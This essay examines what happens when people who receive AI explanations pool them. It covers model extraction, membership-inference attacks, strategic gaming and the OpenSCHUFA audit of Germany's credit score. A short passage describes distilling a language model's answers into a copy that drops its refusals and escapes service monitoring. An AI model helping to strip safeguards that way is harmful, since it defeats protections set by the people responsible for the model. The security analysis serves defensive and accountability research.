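# Transparency and security when the recipients of AI explanations may collude

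## Explanations, the people who receive them, and what collusion means

Organisations that use AI models to make decisions about people often give outsiders some explanation of those decisions. Each explanation reveals a little about the model. People who combine their explanations can learn more than any of them could alone, sometimes enough to build a copy that makes the same decisions. The subject lies between explainable AI, where researchers try to make models' decisions understandable, and model security, where researchers try to stop outsiders from copying models or recovering the private data used to train them.

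Consider a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. A refused applicant gets a letter with a few reasons. The bank's supervisor gets documentation, test results and perhaps a log for reconstructing individual decisions. An auditor hired by the bank may get the code and some of the training data, under a contract that forbids passing them on. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) distinguishes three audiences for such disclosures (the people a model decides about, the public, and commercial competitors) and suggests independent auditors and expert agencies as recipients of material unsuited to general release. It also notes that the audiences overlap, since applicants and competitors are members of the public too. A rival lender can therefore obtain a letter meant for an applicant.

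Other industries have the same arrangement. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection model, an ensemble of 250 decision trees over 87 input features. Regulators want tamper-evident logs of its decisions, fraud analysts want to know which features triggered an alert, and customer-service staff want a short reason they can read to a cardholder.

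The organisation that controls the model and releases the explanations is the owner. A recipient is anyone outside it who gets one.

### Kinds of explanation

The model's output on an input x is f(x), where x is a list of features such as income and debt. The output may be a score or just a decision. An explanation e(x) is whatever the owner releases, besides the output, about why the model gave it. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of structured survey common in security research), write it as e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R). Here φ is the explaining method, D is the model's training data, and R is anything else the method uses, such as a reference set of past customers. The formula also lists what an explanation might reveal: the model, the training data, the applicant's own record and the reference set.

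A toy credit model makes the main kinds of explanation easier to compare. The score is 2 × income − 3 × debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the bank approves anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and debts of $25,000 scores 25, so the bank refuses the loan.

A gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature, here +2 for income and −3 for debt. Because this model is linear, those two numbers specify the whole model except the cut-off.

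A feature attribution divides responsibility for the output among the features. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the gap between this applicant's score and the average score, using a rule from game theory for sharing the gains of a joint effort. If the average applicant earns $60,000 and owes $20,000, the average score is 60, and the gap of −35 splits into −20 for income and −15 for debt. LIME, another common method, varies the input, records the outputs and fits a simple model to the outputs near the original input.

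A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "had your debts been $5,000 lower, we would have approved the loan." Formally, it is the input c closest to x, by a chosen measure of distance, for which f(c) differs from f(x). This c lies at or very near the decision boundary, where refusal turns into approval.

US lenders that turn down an application send an adverse action notice, which usually lists a few principal reasons. Here it might read "debts too high in relation to income; insufficient income". The notice names features but not the numbers. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) observes that regulators justify the notice as a means of preventing discrimination.

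A global summary describes the model as a whole. For the toy bank, it could be the single sentence "A dollar of debt counts against an applicant one and a half times as much as a dollar of income counts in their favour." For a complicated model, it might be a small decision tree that approximates the model's outputs.

A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. If the bank had a language model review applications, the trace might read: "Debts are half of income. The policy allows 40 per cent. Recommend refusal." This would explicitly reveal a rule of the bank's policy. Oksuz and colleagues find that little research on privacy attacks has covered text and language-model interfaces. Much of the relevant work on traces comes from a separate literature on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or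 reasoning of another.

### Pooling and collusion

Pooling means combining, for any purpose, explanations that the owner gave to more than one recipient or account. Pooling is collusion when the owner has forbidden it or did not intend it. Collusion in this sense is not necessarily wrong. For example, if a tenant-screening company's terms forbid applicants to compare their refusal letters, applicants who do so to check whether its model discriminates are colluding.

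Collusion takes three forms. Recipients may share their explanations with each other, as when refused applicants post their letters on a forum. A single actor may open many accounts and collect the explanations sent to each. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and the accounts can look to the owner like unconnected customers. A recipient may also pass material to an unauthorized third party, as when an auditor shows a bank's file to another client.

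Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how passing on a model's answers could become a trade. An attacker who wants to fool a model queries it with altered inputs until one succeeds, then usually discards the other answers. Someone trying to copy the model needs those answers, so the two have reason to make a deal, either selling the answers or splitting the cost of the queries. Their definition of collusion differs from the one used here. They mean explicit coordination in which one attack's results improve another attack, so their definition includes tampering with training data but excludes the tenants with their letters.

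Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) come closer with an older formulation in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*. (MLaaS is machine learning as a service, in which customers pay to query a hosted model.) They treat the adversary as one user or a group, and ask whether any set of k users could jointly reconstruct the model beyond a given accuracy. An owner can answer that question without knowing whether the users have ever been in contact, because it is about what a group could do with what its members hold.

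Their work on decision trees also shows why pooled material can reveal more than its parts do separately. A decision tree sorts inputs into "leaves", each covering a rectangular block of cases that all get the same output. Some services identify the leaf along with the output, and the leaf's identity is then an explanation in the sense above. For each user and leaf, Kesarwani and colleagues record the lowest and highest values of every feature that the user has seen there.

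Suppose one mortgage broker has seen that a leaf covers incomes of $30,000 to $40,000 with debts of $20,000 to $30,000, and another has seen that the same leaf covers incomes of $50,000 to $60,000 with debts of $30,000 to $40,000. Together they know that the leaf covers all incomes from $30,000 to $60,000 with debts from $20,000 to $40,000. This block is six times the size of the square each broker saw, and most of it lies outside both squares.

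### Who chooses the inputs

In passive pooling, the recipients hold only the explanations of their own cases and cannot choose the inputs. For example, a refused applicant's explanation is based on her actual income. In coordinated querying, someone chooses the inputs in order to learn the model and divides them among accounts.

The toy bank shows how much the choice can matter. An actor who wants to know what income the bank requires of someone with $20,000 of debt can start from a range of $0 to $100,000 and halve it with each application, giving an income of $50,000 first and then $25,000 or $75,000, depending on the decision. Ten applications find the threshold to within about $100 from the decisions alone, without explanations. The actor could send each application from a different account. Ten genuine applicants, whose incomes and debts all differ, would learn far less from their ten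 decisions.

Explanations narrow the gap. The applicant above learned that the bank would have approved her with debts of $20,000. A second applicant, with an income of $80,000 and debts of $45,000, would learn that he needed debts of $40,000. If both letters give the smallest sufficient cut in debt, each provides a point on the decision boundary, and two points determine a straight line. If the applicants compared letters and guessed that the rule was linear, they could work out the bank's entire rule without having chosen any inputs. Real models are harder to reconstruct, because a linear rule over 87 features would take 87 such points in sufficiently varied positions, and an ensemble of 250 trees is not linear.

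This distinction affects how widely any result about pooling applies. Security researchers mostly study adversaries who choose their inputs. Kesarwani and colleagues, for instance, simulated one attack that searched methodically for the rule behind each leaf and another, which they regarded as naive, that sent random queries spanning the input space. Even the naive attack covers parts of that space where no genuine customer would appear. Such results may overstate what refused applicants could work out together, while evidence from ordinary customers' cases would understate what one determined actor with a few hundred accounts could do.

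The forms of collusion only partly match this distinction. Forum users usually pool explanations passively, and an actor with many accounts usually designs its queries. But a group of real customers could agree to vary their applications, and a competitor could buy many genuine letters.

### How an explanation reaches an adversary

Oksuz and colleagues, who checked for new work up to 2 August 2026, cover 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model, to find out whether a given record was in its training data, or to reconstruct a private record. They argue that the usual labels hide important differences. Researchers call a service "black-box" if its internal parameters are secret, whether it returns only a decision or a full gradient, even though these give an attacker very different information. Oksuz and colleagues therefore classify attacks by how the adversary gets the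 explanation, and find five routes.

The most direct way for an adversary to get an explanation is to query the service and receive a target-released explanation in return. Many-account collusion normally works this way. An adversary can also compute an attacker-derived explanation from the model's ordinary outputs, for example by training a stand-in model and explaining that. This needs no cooperation from the owner, so switching off the explanation feature does not prevent it.

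Secondary disclosure occurs when the owner explains a decision to one person and the explanation later reaches another through sharing, a leak, interception or theft. Examples include forum posts and forwarded audit files. Query limits do little against it because the adversary may send few queries or none.

Privileged access covers material normally available only during training, debugging or the owner's analysis, such as scores for how strongly each training record influenced a prediction. An auditor may be allowed to see some of it. The remaining route is a released global artifact, such as a published summary model, which anyone can study for as long as they like. Recipients may gain nothing by pooling what they have in this case, because they all have the same artifact.

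None of the five routes depends on how many recipients take part. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by six properties: its goal, the adversary's knowledge of the model, the available outputs, the route to the explanation, auxiliary data, and the budget and adaptivity of the queries. A colluder's contribution has to be counted as auxiliary data or as part of the query budget. They do note that query limits are weak partly because an adversary can spread queries across identities. But their scheme compares kinds of access and does not address how risk grows as more people combine what they have.

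They also separate three roles that researchers tend to merge. The caller sends the query, the data subject is the person whose record the explanation concerns, and the adversary is whoever misuses the result. A refused applicant is normally both caller and data subject. In one attack they review, the adversary first acts as the caller, querying the service with invented records to learn how SHAP values relate to inputs, then obtains a customer's explanation and works backwards to that customer's private features. So applicants who post their letters to examine a bank's model may risk their own privacy as well as the bank's secrets if the letters are detailed enough.

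### Who has received explanations in practice

For some years the question was largely theoretical, because organisations shared few explanations with outsiders. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, was involved in two early studies of the matter. For the first, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so described how their organisations had used them.

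Feature attribution was the most common technique, and the explanations went most often to the organisations' own machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models. One company gave lenders SHAP-style explanations as percentages, such as 55 per cent of a decision being due to the applicant's age. Loan officers and other decision-makers saw them, and customer-support teams could draw on them, but applicants did not see them directly. Interviewees gave several reasons for withholding explanations: the explanations often disagreed with experts' judgement, some took too long to compute, and some carried a privacy risk because they could reveal things about the model or its training data. Bhatt and colleagues report that three organisations raised the privacy concern. Most of the others had little reason to worry about outsiders because their explanations went to colleagues.

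The second study, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), reports on a day-long workshop with 33 participants from five countries: 15 machine-learning developers, 9 policymakers, 6 legal experts and 3 designers. It begins by stating that explainable machine learning was not then providing transparency to people outside the organisations that built the models. Participants thought that different recipients need different kinds of explanation, that people should be able to ask for more or less detail, and that an explanation should tell them what they could do about a decision.

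In one of their examples, participants discussed a tool that explains to people why a landlord's model rejected their rental application. They expected brokers and applicants with institutional knowledge to use the explanations to improve later applications, while already disadvantaged applicants kept being rejected. A broker who handles many applications is in effect pooling explanations, and where only insiders can do this, they get the benefit.

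Explanations have since reached a wider audience, though how much wider is hard to say. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations*, note that Google, Microsoft and IBM have built explanation toolkits into their machine-learning products. Businesses that rent these products can use the toolkits to produce explanations, but they decide separately whether to show them to applicants and patients. Language models have probably widened the audience more, since some services show a reasoning trace, or a summary of one, to anyone who asks a question.

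## The case for restricting explanations

A model's owner can give several largely independent reasons for releasing as little as possible, or for releasing details only under a duty of confidence. For example, a lender with nothing to fear from competitors may still worry about its customers' records. Some of the reasons apply to far fewer models than others.

### Copying and the return on a model

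A lender builds its credit model partly from data on its own bad loans, so the losses on those loans are part of the model's cost. If a rival could reconstruct the model from a few hundred refusal letters, it would benefit from that experience without having made the loans, and it could undercut the original lender. Lenders that expected this would spend less on models. A trade-secret claim might recover some of the loss, but only after the rival had copied the model.

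*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) argues that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their total costs. On that test, profit that an owner loses to a rival lender is mostly a transfer rather than a loss to society, and borrowers may gain from the competition. The main social cost of explanations is the loss of models that nobody builds because copying is too easy. That cost is probably smaller where models go out of date quickly, since a rival with a copy of last year's model still lacks the repayment data to update it.

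### Gaming

People who know a rule can satisfy it without having the quality it is meant to measure. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of loan applicants who hold several credit cards to improve their chances, although this has nothing to do with whether they will repay.

Gaming threatens model owners most when the model detects fraud or money laundering. Suppose a bank's model flags transfers above $9,000 to new payees. A launderer who learns the threshold from an explanation can send $8,900 instead. A refused borrower who learns that her debts are too high can pay some of them off, which makes her a better risk, but a launderer has no comparable honest response. One explanation from a model with 87 features would reveal little, but a criminal group could open many accounts, set off alerts on purpose and compare the explanations.

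This argument assumes that secrecy keeps people from learning the rule, or at least that people who know only part of a rule do less damage than people who know all of it. Researchers have examined this assumption in strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects change their features to get a better result. Most of that work assumes that people know the rule exactly. Ghalme and colleagues dropped that assumption, noting that people learn about secret rules from friends and the media. In Germany, a data-donation platform gathered samples from the public to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score.

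### When applicants guess a secret rule

In Ghalme and colleagues' model, a firm commits to a rule and applicants then change their features, at a cost, to win approval. If the rule is public, applicants respond to it directly. If it is secret, each applicant sees the features of m other people and the firm's decisions about them, estimates the rule from these and responds to the estimate. The firm expects gaming and sets its rule as if applicants knew it. Ghalme and colleagues call this firm optimistic because it assumes that small errors in the applicants' estimates will do it little harm.

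The toy bank shows how small errors can do a lot of harm. Suppose an applicant can raise her score by up to 10 points with cosmetic changes, such as moving a debt into a relative's name. A bank that wants to lend only to people with a true score of 40 or more can set its cut-off at 50. If the cut-off is public, the bank makes no mistakes, because everyone with a true score between 40 and 50 raises their score to 50 and gets the loan, while nobody below 40 can reach 50.

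Now suppose the cut-off is secret and applicants believe it is 49. Those with true scores from 40 to just under 49 inflate them to exactly 49, and the bank refuses them. Those from 49 to just under 50 think they already qualify and change nothing, so the bank refuses them too. Because the applicants' estimate was wrong by one point, the bank loses every good customer between 40 and 50.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the firm's error rate with a secret rule minus its error rate with the same rule made public:

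POP = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the firm's rule, f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it, and err(f, g) is the share of applicants the firm misjudges when they respond to g. Let E be the set of applicants whose decision depends on whether the rule is secret. They prove that everyone in E would get an approval under the public rule and gets a refusal under the secret one. Refusing the good risks in E is a new mistake, while refusing the bad risks corrects an old one. The bad risks in E cannot outnumber the firm's errors under the public rule, because approving them was one of those errors. It follows that

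POP ≥ P(E) − 2 err(f, f)

so secrecy costs the firm more than openness whenever E contains more than twice the share of applicants that the firm misjudges under the public rule. For example, a lender that misjudges 3 per cent of applicants with a public rule is certain to do worse in secret if secrecy changes the decision for more than 6 per cent.

They then simulated gaming on 20,222 real loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. When each applicant had few examples to learn from, the secret rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom the public rule would have approved. Creditworthy here means that Prosper had given the request a good grade, not that the borrower repaid. In that case the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points. It fell as applicants saw more examples, to about 4 points when each had 4,096, so this particular firm would benefit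 if applicants pooled what they knew.

The result supports openness less than it may seem to. Ghalme and colleagues also construct a population, a mixture of two overlapping groups, in which secrecy reduces the firm's errors however much applicants learn. And the optimistic firm has already allowed for gaming. If the toy bank had kept and published its original cut-off of 40, anyone with a true score of 30 could have got a loan. A bank in that position is right to prefer secrecy, at least until it changes the cut-off.

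The result probably doesn't apply well to fraud detection, which none of these experiments covered. A strict public rule works for lending because good applicants also make the effort to meet the stricter standard. Honest cardholders are unlikely to change how they shop to avoid an alert, so a stricter rule would mostly produce false alarms.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an owner that keeps revising its rule. Applicants cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. The weight on each past rule is multiplied by a factor γ < 1 for every round since its use. In some settings, hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is tenfold for γ = 0.9. In others, the multiplier is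 the number of kinds of applicant who can make themselves look alike. With ordinary applicants, hiding the rule might add far fewer mistakes.

### Groups with different amounts of information

Secret rules also affect some people more than others. In one of Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, a Prosper user would have got her loan on her true record. She tried to infer the rule from a group of contacts, only one of whom had got a loan. This misled her, and the changes she then made led to her rejection.

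Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) model such differences in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*. An owner applies a secret linear scoring rule to two groups. Members of each group see the features and scores of their own peers and fit a linear rule to them. They can learn only about features that vary among those peers. If everyone in a group rents, for example, nobody in it can find out how owning a home affects the score. The group therefore learns Πw, the projection of the rule w onto the directions in which its members differ. Each person then changes their features based on the group's estimate, and these changes may be harder for one group than the other. Unlike in Ghalme and colleagues' model, the changes can affect people's true quality, and the owner chooses the rule that maximizes the total improvement across both groups.

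Even with this well-meaning owner, one group's true quality can fall. Neither group gets worse if their costs are equal or proportional, so a difference in information alone cannot cause the decline. If the costs are equal and of a simple form, the gap between the groups' improvements is at most ‖Π₁w* − Π₂w*‖, where w* is the rule that best predicts true quality. Groups that learn the same things about w* therefore improve equally.

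Bechavod and colleagues checked this on credit data from Taiwan, using groups they thought resembled real social circles. The gap was 0.34 between applicants aged 25 or under and older applicants, against a limit of 0.50. It was only 0.05 between groups with different education, against a limit of 0.52, so different information need not produce very different outcomes.

For a lender, this weakens the gaming argument, because secrecy mainly keeps the rule from people without well-informed peers. Bechavod and colleagues add that if everyone knows the rule, the most accurate rule makes no group worse off, which gives even a self-interested bank some reason to publish its rule. But their result concerns people who can become better borrowers and has little bearing on money launderers.

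A vague explanation is not necessarily a safe compromise. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models people who receive a noisy signal of a scoring rule. If they treat the signal as accurate, the gap between groups that differ in how easily they can change can grow without limit as the noise increases, and the group that can change more easily may suffer more. The gap stays bounded if people weigh the signal against what they already believed.

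### The people in the training data

Explanations can also expose people who never applied to the owner for anything. In a membership inference attack, an adversary who already has someone's record tries to find out whether the owner used it to train the model. If the training data came from diabetic patients, an adversary who correctly infers that the record was used learns that the person has diabetes.

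*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether gradients reveal if a record was in a model's training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to such a record hardly alter the output and its gradient is small. The attack classifies a record as training data if the entries of its gradient vary little. Half of the records used to test the attack were training data, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

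The attack did better than guessing on shopping histories with 600 features and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It did no better than guessing on US census records or diabetic patient data, which had far fewer features. The models also differed in how much they had overfitted (learned the peculiarities of their training data). The Texas model was right on 98 per cent of its training records but only 52 per cent of new ones, while the census model was right on 85 per cent of both.

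Withholding gradients would also be of limited use against an attacker who knows the correct answer for a record and can see how confident the model is in that answer, because the attacker can use the size of the model's error instead. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that adding gradients improved the attack.

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, ran similar tests with counterfactual explanations. Their attacks use the distance between a person's record and the counterfactual, and need only one counterfactual per person. This is closer to what a refused applicant receives than repeated queries are. The stronger attack compares this distance with distances from other models the attacker has trained, so it assumes the attacker has similar data and knows the owner's methods.

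The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest reported AUC was 0.679, on home-equity credit data, with a method that uses a generative model to keep the suggested changes realistic. Other tests on the same data gave AUCs between 0.49 and 0.59. On the census and diabetes data, every result was within about 0.01 of chance.

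An average can hide a serious risk to a few people, so Pawelczyk and colleagues also report the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly accuses only 1 per cent of non-members. In the home-equity case, it found 5.1 per cent. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attacker would name about 51 members and 10 non-members, so most of the accusations would be correct. With 100,000 non-members, the attacker would make about 1,000 false accusations and the same 51 correct ones. The result is therefore most worrying when the attacker already has a short list of likely members.

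Later attacks have done better in some settings. Oksuz and colleagues report AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931 for an attack on an image model, although part of the gain came from a new way of querying rather than from the explanations. In another study they review, which used recordings of brain activity, adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent. They conclude that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe, so an owner has to test its own model and explanations. It should also check unusual records separately, because these tend to leak most.

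Pooling matters most for explanations that show the training examples behind a decision. Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker who chose queries carefully could recover almost the whole training set when records had many features. Members of minorities were especially at risk, because unusual records have more influence on a model. Random queries recovered far fewer records, because the same few influential ones kept reappearing. This suggests that ordinary recipients who compared their explanations would recover much less than a coordinated group.

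### Copies without safeguards

The owner of a capable language model may worry more about what a copy could do than about a rival's profits. Some safeguards are part of the model's behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon, while others are part of the service around it, such as monitoring and the power to close an account. The service's safeguards don't apply to a new model that someone else trains on the original's answers and reasoning. That person can also leave the refusals out of the training data, and may well do so if they want the capability for a harmful purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised this concern about copies of their own models.

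The argument justifies restricting explanations only for models whose misuse could do serious harm. A reconstructed credit-scoring model does not pose this danger. Even for a language model, the added risk depends on how much of the original's ability the copy retains and on whether people could already get an equally capable model without safeguards.

### Disclosures that the owner cannot recall

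An owner can switch off an explanation service but cannot take back the letters it has already sent, so it has to judge each new explanation together with all the earlier ones. With a linear rule over 87 features, the 87th letter may be the one that lets colluding recipients reconstruct the rule, yet a bank that checked each letter separately would find nothing wrong with it. The bank also cannot know which letters people have already shared, so a cautious bank would assume that they have shared them all.

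Attackers' methods also improve. Oksuz and colleagues describe how attacks that use counterfactuals progressed from making approximate copies to exactly recovering some decision trees and linear models. An explanation that seemed harmless when it was released may be more useful years later to someone who still has it.

Replacing the model limits the damage, since old letters describe the old rule. How much it helps depends on how far the new model differs from the old one. Replacement does not help a person in the training data whose diagnosis an attacker has already inferred.

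### Copying from outputs alone

The main objection to restricting explanations is that an attacker can copy a model without them. In the toy bank example, the decisions on ten applications were enough to find a cut-off. Oksuz and colleagues find that explanations an attacker derives from a model's outputs provide part of the advantage of official ones. Withholding explanations would then deprive honest recipients of them without stopping a determined attacker.

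Owners reply that explanations reduce the effort needed to copy a model, and that more people will attempt it as a result. In one comparison that Oksuz and colleagues review, copying a model that recognises handwritten digits to 95 per cent accuracy took 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 plain labels. Attacks that need fewer queries are also harder to detect.

The strength of the reply depends on what the owner releases. The toy bank's gradient revealed everything except the cut-off, whereas an adverse action notice probably helps a copier very little. The reply therefore gives a lender a good reason to withhold gradients but hardly any reason to withhold the notice.

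## The case for letting recipients pool explanations

An applicant with a refusal letter from a bank knows what the bank told her but not how it treated anyone else. Finding out whether a model discriminates, is inconsistent or relies on bad data requires comparing decisions about many people. The model's owner can do this, and so can a regulator with access to the owner's files. Supporters of pooling think recipients should be able to do it too, without asking the owner.

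### What one explanation cannot show

Suppose the toy bank secretly refuses everyone from one district and tells them that their debts are too high for their income. A woman there earns $60,000 and owes $20,000. By the bank's official rule she scores 60 and should get the loan, but she doesn't know the rule, and since she does have debts, the reason sounds plausible. Then she meets a man from another district who earns $55,000, owes $22,000 and got a loan. He earns less and owes more than she does, so the reason the bank gave her cannot be the whole truth.

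Two cases were enough because the bank's reason implied that it would also refuse anyone who earned less and owed more. An owner that can forbid applicants to compare explanations can give every one of them a reason like this, and none will be able to refute it. The owner may even give a false reason without knowing it, because a method such as LIME only approximates the model.

Discrimination usually takes more letters to detect. Suppose a group of applicants finds that the bank refused 40 per cent of the women among them and 30 per cent of the men. With 20 people of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. With 400 of each, it would do so about 3 times in 1,000. The gap might still reflect differences in income or debt, so the group would have to compare men and women with similar finances, which takes even more letters. Explanations help by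 indicating which features to compare.

### OpenSCHUFA

The best-known attempt to do this with a credit score is OpenSCHUFA, the German data-donation project. SCHUFA, a private company, is Germany's leading credit bureau, and landlords, lenders and mobile networks use its scores. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, SCHUFA held records on about 70 million people in 2018 and got them from some 9,000 partners, such as banks and telephone companies.

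Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that SCHUFA could keep its formula secret. *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), an article in the German banking trade journal bank und markt, lists among the court's reasons that competitors would copy the formula and that disclosure would make its predictions less accurate.

Supervisory authorities could see the algorithm, but this was a weaker safeguard than it sounds because the credit bureaus themselves commissioned and paid for the expert reports used to check their secret algorithms. In *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz* ("A measured society needs transparency"), Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner (2018) point out this practice and call for it to stop at once. Two of the three had led a study of scoring for the German government's advisory council on consumer affairs.

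The foundation's German branch and AlgorithmWatch, another non-profit, launched OpenSCHUFA in February 2018. The campaign encouraged Germans to use their existing right to see the data SCHUFA held on them, then photograph the main table and upload it without their names. According to AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA*, donors could also choose to give details such as their age, gender, income, postcode and how often they had moved in the past two years. The project was cheap by the standards of a corporate audit, with €22,000 budgeted for software and €11,000 for analysis and publications in its crowdfunding appeal.

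The project generated about 100,000 data requests to companies in ten months, the Open Knowledge Foundation reported in November 2018. More than 30,000 of them went to SCHUFA, and these led to more than 3,000 donated reports, so roughly nine out of ten people who requested their report never donated it. Patrick Stotz, a data journalist at *Der Spiegel*, explained why in the *Columbia Journalism Review* interview *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019). The reports came on paper after several weeks, and the organisers could not send reminders because they had not collected email addresses, which they did to keep donors anonymous.

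Data journalists at *Der Spiegel* and Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, used text-recognition software to turn the photographs into a table. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* puts the number of reports they analysed at roughly 2,000, but also lists a *Der Spiegel* methods article whose headline mentions 2,800 records.

### What the journalists found

There had been four versions of SCHUFA's score since 1997, and several were in use at once because banks could still buy older ones. In one case, versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 per cent for the same person. Köppen, who headed the broadcaster's data team, reports in *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important* that SCHUFA's own website described the newer versions as more accurate. An applicant could therefore do worse because her bank had not updated. SCHUFA had scheduled version 1 for retirement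 in June 2018 and version 2 in June 2019.

This finding depended less on pooling than the others did. The free reports listed scores from several versions, so an attentive reader could have noticed the difference in her own report, though she could not have known whether hers was an isolated case.

The journalists also found that SCHUFA held at most three pieces of business information on almost a quarter of the donors, yet it gave them scores to two decimal places. Some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA had nothing negative on file about them. Older people, women and people who seldom moved tended to score better.

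A score is a prediction, and people who have never missed a payment still differ in how likely they are to miss one. Poor scores for people without negative entries are therefore not enough to show that "the scoring procedure is broken", as the Open Knowledge Foundation concluded from them. bank und markt makes a similar point about young men, who have higher rates of over-indebtedness in all the German debtor statistics. To show that SCHUFA rated young men too harshly, the journalists would have needed to know which donors later failed to pay, and credit reports do not contain that information. Pooled explanations can show that a model treats two groups differently, but outsiders usually need data on outcomes to show that the difference is unjustified.

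Nobody worked out the formula. When the results came out, the foundation was still trying to decipher parts of it and could not say how age, gender and moving house affected the score, or whether SCHUFA used them separately or together.

### Who donated

For estimating percentages, critics were wrong to complain that the sample was too small. SCHUFA calculated that it covered 0.0042 per cent of the 67.5 million people in its files, but a random sample of 2,800 people gives a percentage to within about 2 points, whether the population is one million or 67 million.

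The main difficulty was that people chose whether to donate. The journalists said their data were not representative, and the foundation acknowledged that donors came mainly from certain social groups. bank und markt suspected that people with mediocre ratings were keenest to take part. If so, the effect could be large. Suppose that 10 per cent of people with clean records have poor scores, and that they are three times as likely to donate as the rest. Then 25 per cent of donors with clean records will have poor scores. Collecting ten times as many donations would not correct this bias, but it would make the estimate look more precise.

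This problem doesn't affect some findings. If a donor has two different scores on the same report, it doesn't matter why she donated. The comparison of younger and older men is less secure, but it would mislead only if a poor score increased the likelihood of donating more for younger men than for older men.

The organisers had planned to correct the sample by appealing to groups missing from it. They gave up because SCHUFA began putting much less information in its reports after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, even though the law was intended to give people more access to their data. For example, reports no longer listed scores from several versions, and the foundation could not use reports that arrived after the change. Giving each recipient less information had much the same effect as forbidding pooling.

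### SCHUFA's response

SCHUFA had opposed the campaign from the start. In a February 2018 statement quoted in bank und markt (2018), it called the project contrary to the interests of the economy and society. It argued that anyone who published the formula would be aiding abuse and fraud, and asked who would want such details other than people hoping to manipulate their scores. SCHUFA answered the journalists' questions at length but forbade them to quote or even summarise the answers.

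Eight years later, SCHUFA published a points system. According to BIIA (2026), a trade association for the business-information industry, the new score launched on 17 March 2026, and SCHUFA and its partner service bonify had more than 900,000 new users by 20 April. The score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria, so people can check the addition. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. Expatica, a website for people living abroad, lists some of the criteria, including the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, recent credit inquiries, and time at the current address. A record without payment defaults can earn up to 264 points.

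The address criterion is consistent with what the journalists found in 2018, although it cannot confirm how the older formula worked. Publishing the new criteria weakens SCHUFA's claim that disclosure would assist fraud, but does not refute it, because SCHUFA could choose those criteria knowing that everyone would see them, and the score is too recent for its effect on defaults to be clear.

SCHUFA also still has several scores in use at once, as it did in 2018. It says that only about 25 per cent of the companies that used its industry scores have adopted the new score, and it has given the others until the end of 2028 to replace six older ones. Most of these companies therefore use a different score from the one a customer sees when she checks her points, although SCHUFA claims that consumers and companies now see the same score.

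The OpenSCHUFA campaign was at most one cause among several, and it is hard to say how much credit it deserves. SCHUFA's stated reasons are that consumer behaviour had changed since it developed its previous scores in 2016 and that people wanted control over their data. European court rulings and new German legislation had also increased the pressure on it.

### Complaints about the new score

Consumer advisers have since pooled people's experiences of the new score in a simpler way. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), draws on cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. One man said he had more than €300,000 in accessible funds, no debts and a score of 695. Another said the old system had raised his rating one day before the new one sharply lowered it. People in several German states objected to losing points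 for switching providers or moving house.

vzbv warns that these cases say nothing about how common the problems are, because advisers recorded the most striking ones. Some of the complaints may also rest on a misunderstanding, since SCHUFA has told people that they cannot directly compare the old and new scores. The collection is still useful for finding out what to investigate. It also reveals a limit of publishing a formula. People can add up their points and still not understand why a new credit card should count against them, and some who asked SCHUFA about it got only general replies.

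### The argument from computer security

Supporters of openness often cite computer security, where "security by obscurity" is a term of criticism. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military communications. He held that a system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it.

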